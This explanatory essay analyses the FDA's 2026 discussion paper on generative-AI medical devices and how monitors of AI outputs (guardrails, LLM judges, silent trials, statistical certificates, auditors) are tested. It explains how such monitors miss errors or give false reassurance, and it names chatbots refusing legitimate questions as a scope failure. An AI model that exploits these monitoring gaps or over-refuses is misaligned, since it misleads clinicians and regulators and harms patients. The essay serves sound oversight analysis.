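The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. It is a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, not draft guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could be years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on earlier kinds of AI device in 2019 and issued key guidance only years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

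The FDA doubts that ordinary software testing will work for products that accept any question and can answer it differently each time. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The agency also has little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. A possible exception is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, describes UpDoc as a narrow LLM function that works under a clinician's supervision.

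The FDA's grid rates a product on what it does and on how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision and acting alone. The harm scale runs from limited to severe.

Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An instruction is still an instruction if "talk to your doctor" is added. The FDA would also count a cautious chatbot sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm.

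Monitors are hard to place on this grid. A detector that underlines a doubtful sentence gives information, while a guardrail that rewrites the sentence takes action, possibly unsupervised, so it seems right to ask for more evidence about the guardrail. But a monitor can do the most damage when it produces no output. If it fails to flag a note that leaves out an allergy, the harm depends on whether a doctor would otherwise have read the note carefully. The maker therefore can't place the monitor on the grid without knowing which checks its customers have dropped.

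Covington adds that the FDA does not specify how much evidence it would require for each region of the grid, or how the regions correspond to the existing device classes.

### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The FDA models testing on how doctors qualify, through exams followed by supervised practice. The equivalent of the exam is benchmarking, in which testers run the product on a large set of cases without involving patients. They would test the finished product as customers will use it, not just the general-purpose model underneath. For a guardrail, this could expose faults like the one in NeMo Guardrails, where the detector worked but the surrounding software did not act on its output.

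Innolitics lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover, depending on the product:

- Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the product's intended scope and admitting uncertainty.
- Four concern clinical skill: knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication.
- Two concern consistency, across repeated or reworded questions and across groups of patients.
- One concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It covers planning, noticing errors in the tools they use and stopping for human approval.

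Several of these elements penalise errors in both directions. For example, a chatbot fails the test of scope if it refuses legitimate questions or answers dangerous ones. The same principle would require reporting a monitor's false alarm rate as well as its sensitivity.

The maker would fix the methods and pass marks in advance. The adjudicators, who decide whether each output is right, would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. According to Innolitics, the FDA writes that this requirement "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Hippocratic AI's results would probably not qualify, because the company's own nurses reviewed the calls that raised concerns.

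Independence of this kind prevents a company from marking its own work, but Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies can still share mistakes. An LLM adjudicator would therefore also need testing on errors that people had found in the product's output.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on a law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz also notes that the FDA does not discuss how makers should set the requirements that determine pass marks. This is a serious gap for monitors, because a sensitivity of 90% could be excellent for a second check and unacceptable for the only check. A pass mark also has to affect the decision once the results are in, yet the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis tool after the tool had missed one of its pass marks.

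Clinical confirmation corresponds to supervised practice. The FDA describes five forms, from the least to the most demanding.

| Form | What happens | What it could show about a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product runs on data from past patients | Misses and false alarms, if people have labelled the cases |
| Shadow deployment | The product runs on live cases with its output hidden from staff | The same, on current cases and the hospital's own systems |
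| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the product | Whether it catches errors that testers provoke on purpose |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the product's output on real cases | Whether its flags, and its decisions not to flag, were right |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients as staff use the product, sometimes in a randomised trial | Whether staff act on alarms and patients do better |

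Shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, can catch a model's failures before anyone relies on it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian model that predicts from ultrasound scans which infants have an obstructed kidney. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in its first silent trial. The team found that the patients' ages, the affected side and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. No patient's treatment had depended on the faulty version. But because staff never see the output, a silent trial can't show whether they would ignore the alarms or become less vigilant when there were none.

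The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every product. Where there is no single right answer, it suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how that comparison would fit with legal liability. The comparison could also set a low bar for a monitor, since clinicians working without software in the *CARE* experiment missed about half of the important omissions. A monitor that did as well as the average clinician could be useful as a second reader, but it should not replace the clinician's own reading.

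Innolitics reports that the FDA asks how large such studies should be. Suppose a monitor's true sensitivity is 90% and the tester wants to measure it to within five percentage points either way:

number of errors needed = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

If 1% of outputs contain an error, someone has to read about 13,800 outputs in full to find 138. Planting errors would take far less work, but Suki's judges caught a much smaller share of real errors than of planted ones. A sensible compromise would be a large test on planted errors and a smaller one on real errors, with the two results reported separately.

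### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. It describes three ways the maker could monitor a product: repeat the benchmark at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for declining performance as patients, data or models change.

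The arguments for this trade are good. A study done before sale tests one version on one group of patients, and the product may have changed by the time a hospital buys it. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. It also lets a small company start earning money before it has paid for all its evidence. Innolitics, which makes these arguments, has lobbied the FDA for the trade since 2024 and sells help with device submissions, but that doesn't make the arguments wrong.

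There is some precedent too. Lenz points to FDA guidance that allows data collected after sale to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, though in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use it. She also notes that current quality rules require retesting when the maker changes a device's design. A generative product's performance can drift without a design change, so the FDA may need new rules or powers.

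However, the trade is only as good as the monitor. Suppose the FDA allows a medical chatbot onto the market on the condition that serious errors stay below 2 in 10,000 conversations. The chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, and its true rate is 5 in 10,000, so it makes 50 serious errors a month. A monitor with 90% sensitivity finds 45 of them, and the company has to act. A monitor with 30% sensitivity finds 15, which looks like a rate of 1.5 in 10,000, and the chatbot stays on sale. In general:

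measured rate = sensitivity × true rate

so the measured rate exceeds the limit only when

true rate > limit ÷ sensitivity

If a monitor detected 30% of serious errors, their actual rate could reach about 6.7 in 10,000 before the monitoring showed a problem. A less sensitive monitor would make the product look safer because it would miss more of these errors.

Having clinicians review a random sample avoids this problem but is slow. If they read 500 conversations a month, they can expect to see one serious error every four months. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to read about 6,000, which would take a year. By then the chatbot would have made about 600 serious errors. Repeating the benchmark is faster. It should catch a bad software update if the benchmark contains the kind of case that got worse, but it won't detect a new kind of patient.

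A maker could combine these methods by having clinicians audit doubtful conversations more often, as the operators of *PinSieve* do. The maker would still have to establish the monitor's sensitivity before the product goes on sale, and gathering that evidence would offset some of what the trade saves on evidence about the product. The maker and the FDA would also need to agree beforehand what error rate would take the product off the market, because a company with thousands of customers would have a strong incentive to dispute it later.

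Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes inspecting only devices whose consistency has raised objective concerns after sale. It notes that section 522 of the device law already lets the FDA order a maker to collect data on a marketed device. Targeted inspection would cost much less than monitoring every device. But it can begin only after someone notices a problem, so it is poorly suited to a tool whose main fault is missing things.

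### Software that supervises software

Clinicians can't read 100,000 conversations a month, so the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency recognises these agents would also need evaluation.

Innolitics has suggested a way to label 10,000 radiology reports using an LLM judge. People would label 1,000 of the reports, and the judge would learn from those labels and label the rest. Engineers and radiologists would audit the judge, which would have to meet acceptance rates above 95%, and a second leading model would also check it.

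Labelling 1,000 reports is a serious effort, but it may not establish much about misses. If 1% of the reports contain an error, the 1,000 will include only ten. Even if the judge catches all ten, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

When one AI model judges another's reports, an acceptance rate above 95% doesn't show that the reports are accurate. A judge that approved every report would exceed that rate, and the judge might share the first model's mistakes. To avoid relying only on software to check software, people have to label enough real errors to test the judge, including errors in reports it approved.

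Automated checks are better suited to detecting change. Many medical AI companies build on another company's model, which that company may update without warning. Innolitics proposes running the same tests every night and comparing the results with earlier ones. A sudden difference would show that something had changed, and people could then investigate, even if the automated judge was not accurate enough to show whether the product had become better or worse.

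The FDA also suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as known weaknesses and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. The file might help the FDA's reviewers, but hospitals would not see it, and Innolitics reports that the agency expects developers to have "limited incentive to disclose".

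### What companies, hospitals and doctors want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the grid to decide how much evidence a company needs. It opposes using the grid to decide a device's legal class, which the law already settles in other ways. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two companies could otherwise place the same product differently. It also warns against sharp cutoffs, because if a small step across the grid brought a much heavier burden, companies would design products to avoid the cutoff rather than to address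 the risk.

The Chamber would also replace the idea of "competency", which suggests general ability, with tests of particular tasks. Results on monitors support this, because a judge that does well on one benchmark or type of error can do badly on another.

Device makers have argued that existing quality rules already cover much of the monitoring. In comments on an earlier FDA request in 2025, reported by MedTech Dive, the trade group AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could harm both safety and innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes similar comments from other groups. The strongest version of this argument is that a company that has to monitor a harmless tool as closely as a dangerous one will have fewer people to watch the dangerous one.

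If the FDA granted both Innolitics's and AdvaMed's requests, products could go on sale with less evidence and no new duty to collect the rest. AdvaMed, which represents different interests, was not commenting on Innolitics's proposal to collect some of the evidence after sale instead of before.

Vaidya reports that provider groups want makers held responsible because makers are best placed to test their own products. The American Hospital Association wrote its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations. According to 24x7, the association warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to monitor complex AI, and called for training and possibly funding. It sent the FDA further recommendations on generative AI in October 2026, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory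 frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

The FDA has not decided how makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share the monitoring. It is seeking comment on that and on whether qualified third parties could run benchmarks or keep the test data, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Even if makers ran all the large tests, the local checks left to hospitals would take staff time, so hospitals might need the kind of funding the hospital association mentions.

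The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. This approach is appealing because regulators and companies have limited time and should spend most of it where a mistake could do the most harm. But the risk from a monitor is hard to measure because it depends on how much staff relax their own checks.

ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organisation, has a contract with the FDA to develop real-world evaluation. This could give the agency a source of evidence other than manufacturers. The value of that evidence for monitors will depend on whether ECRI also examines cases that raised no alarm.

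### Reporting guidelines and hospital guidance

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, such as sepsis alerts. Authors should report where their data came from, how they determined the outcome, how they chose the sample size, how they handled missing data and how well the model performed. A related checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, covers studies of large language models.

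*DECIDE-AI* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers the stage when clinicians first use a decision-support tool with real patients. It has 17 AI-specific reporting items and ten general ones. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how closely they followed the tool's advice, any errors or harms, and any changes to the tool during the study. Readers need these details to tell whether an alarm led to anything.

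Neither guideline sets a minimum accuracy, and reporting a bad test in full does not make it a better test. Journals can require the checklists, but nobody can make a company follow them in a white paper. However, a buyer could ask the vendor to fill one in before a meeting. This would take the vendor a few hours if the tests had been done properly, and the buyer would learn something from any answers left blank.

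Guidance for hospitals is more general. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven parts, including governance, quality monitoring after a tool is in use, and confidential reporting of safety events. It recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool and match the amount of monitoring to the risk.

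The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how many unflagged cases to read or what miss rate is too high. A hospital could follow it by tracking complaints and user satisfaction, neither of which measures missed errors. But the Joint Commission has more influence over hospitals than any research guideline does. If it made local testing a condition of accreditation, many hospitals that don't test now would probably start.

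In *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Duke University propose SCRIBE, a method for evaluating AI scribes that is specific enough to copy. It combines human review, automatic scores, simulated difficult cases and LLM evaluators. They tried it on recordings of 40 real visits, using a scribe they had built. The notes were fluent and clear, but did less well on factual accuracy and on capturing new medications. A hospital that had only asked doctors whether the notes read well could have missed these weaknesses.

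SCRIBE tests the scribe and not the monitor, but the same clinician review could be used to test both. Once clinicians have found the errors in a set of notes, the hospital can run the monitor on those notes and count how many of the errors it catches. Forty visits would yield too few serious errors for a precise estimate, so several hospitals would have to pool their results.

Kellogg and colleagues propose organising monitoring by what a model does, such as summarising or translating, instead of checking every application separately. If one LLM summarises both discharge papers and referral letters, a fault found in one would prompt the hospital to check the other. This could save a lot of work in a hospital with dozens of AI tools. But the same ability can vary between tasks. A detector might do well on summaries overall and badly on those from the children's ward, so the hospital would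 still need some checks on each use.

### Assurance laboratories and their conflicts

If small hospitals can't test tools and makers can't be trusted to, independent laboratories are an obvious solution. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed them. A laboratory could keep its test cases secret so that companies couldn't tune their products to them. It could test rival products on the same cases, with the same definition of an error, and spread the cost over many buyers. Reliable, comparable results would also let buyers reward the better vendors, which they couldn't do in Akerlof's market for used cars.

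Those best able to run such laboratories often have an interest in the results. University hospitals have the data and expertise, but many also build AI tools, invest in the companies that sell them, or already use them. Suchi Saria, who co-wrote the proposal, founded Bayesian Health, whose sepsis tool is the kind of product a laboratory would test. In 2024, CHAI proposed that laboratories disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Disclosure helps, but a laboratory that depends on vendors' fees still has a reason not to fail too many of their products.

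There is good evidence that the method of payment matters, although it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A network of AI laboratories could copy all three measures and also publish failed tests, so that a vendor couldn't shop around for a pass.

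An honest laboratory can rule out a bad detector and give a good estimate of what a detector catches on standard cases. But it can't test the detector in every hospital, so hospitals would still need to do the same local checks they would do after a maker's own test.

### A statistical certificate for a guardrail

Some researchers propose giving a guardrail a mathematical guarantee, such as that it will miss at most 5% of errors. One method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses past cases to set limits on future mistakes. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to many kinds of error, including missed cases.

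Suppose the guardrail gives every output a score and flags those at or above a threshold. People read outputs in full until they have found 199 errors, then sort the errors by the guardrail's score and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next error comes from the same source as the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The guardrail misses it only if it takes one of the ten lowest:

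chance of missing the next error = 10 ÷ (199 + 1) = 5%

This works for any guardrail, however bad its scores are, and nobody has to know how the model works.

The promised 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 199 errors that people might have collected, so the threshold at a particular hospital may be too high by chance. The guardrail's true miss rate there will be above 5% if fewer than ten of the 199 errors came from the lowest-scoring 5% of all errors, which has about a 46% chance of happening.

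A hospital that wants more confidence can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score instead. The true miss rate then exceeds 5% only if fewer than five of the 199 came from the lowest-scoring 5%. The binomial distribution gives the chance:

P(4 or fewer of 199, at 5% each) ≈ 2.7%

The lower threshold will also produce more false alarms, which the certificate does not limit. A guardrail with random scores could get the same certificate as an excellent one by flagging about 95% of everything.

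The guarantee lapses when the errors change. Suppose 90% of a scribe's errors are invented statements, of which the guardrail misses 2%, and 10% are missing facts, of which it misses 30%. Overall, it misses

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

which is within the limit. The vendor then updates the scribe so that it invents much less, and half of the remaining errors are missing facts:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

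The guardrail has not changed, and the scribe may make fewer errors in total, but the share of errors that gets past the guardrail has more than tripled. A new clinic, a new kind of patient or a change to the guardrail could have a similar effect. In each case, the hospital would have to collect new errors and set the threshold again.

At a 1% error rate, finding 199 errors means reading about 19,900 outputs, which takes about 1,660 hours at five minutes each. A vendor might save time by using planted errors, but the certificate would then apply only to planted errors. The vendor might also use errors from outputs that the guardrail had already flagged. Those errors have high scores by definition, so the threshold would be too high and the certificate would be wrong when issued.

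### Assessors and auditors at AI developers

AI developers that build monitors for their own use have begun to give outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

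This kind of access could solve the hardest problem in testing a monitor, because an embedded assessor who can see the records could have people label a random sample of what the monitor passed. Whether that happens will depend on the agreed scope. The companies also chose their assessors, so the lesson from Gujarat applies here too.

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline set by the White House. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors would audit against, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have auditors. That order could work if the auditors help to write demanding standards, but a company could also pick an auditor who expects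 little.

### How the proposals compare

A test of a monitor is useful, rather than merely reassuring, if it meets five conditions: someone independent labels the cases, someone looks for errors among the cases the monitor passed, the results include a figure for false alarms, the test takes place where staff will use the tool, and someone repeats it after an update. No single proposal covers all five, but their gaps differ enough that a buyer could combine several, for example by asking for laboratory results before purchase and then running a silent trial.

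| Proposal | Independent labels | Missed cases sampled | False alarms reported | Local testing | Retesting after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | Yes | Partly, through clinicians' review of samples | Partly, as needless escalation or refusal | Optional | Yes |
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors describe how they set the labels | No requirement | Depends on the measures chosen | Authors describe the setting | No requirement |
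| DECIDE-AI | No requirement | No requirement | Partly, through reports of errors | Yes, at the study site | Authors report changes during the study |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Partly, through continued monitoring |
| SCRIBE | Partly; the team had built the scribe | Yes, for the scribe's errors | Not covered; it tests scribes | Yes | Possible |
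| Silent trial | Depends on who labels | Only if someone reads unflagged cases | Yes | Yes | Only if the hospital repeats it |
| Monitoring by capability | Depends on the hospital | Depends on the hospital | Depends on the hospital | Yes, but shared across uses | Yes, if monitoring continues |
| Assurance laboratory | Yes, if free of conflicts | Yes, on its own test cases | Yes, if it publishes them | No | Only if the maker resubmits |
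| Statistical certificate | Depends on who labels | Yes, if people read outputs in full | No | Only with local errors | Essential, or the guarantee lapses |
| Embedded assessors | Possible | Depends on the agreed scope | Depends on the agreed scope | Yes, inside the company | Possible while access lasts |
| White House auditors | Standards not yet due | Standards not yet due | Standards not yet due | Standards not yet due | Standards not yet due |
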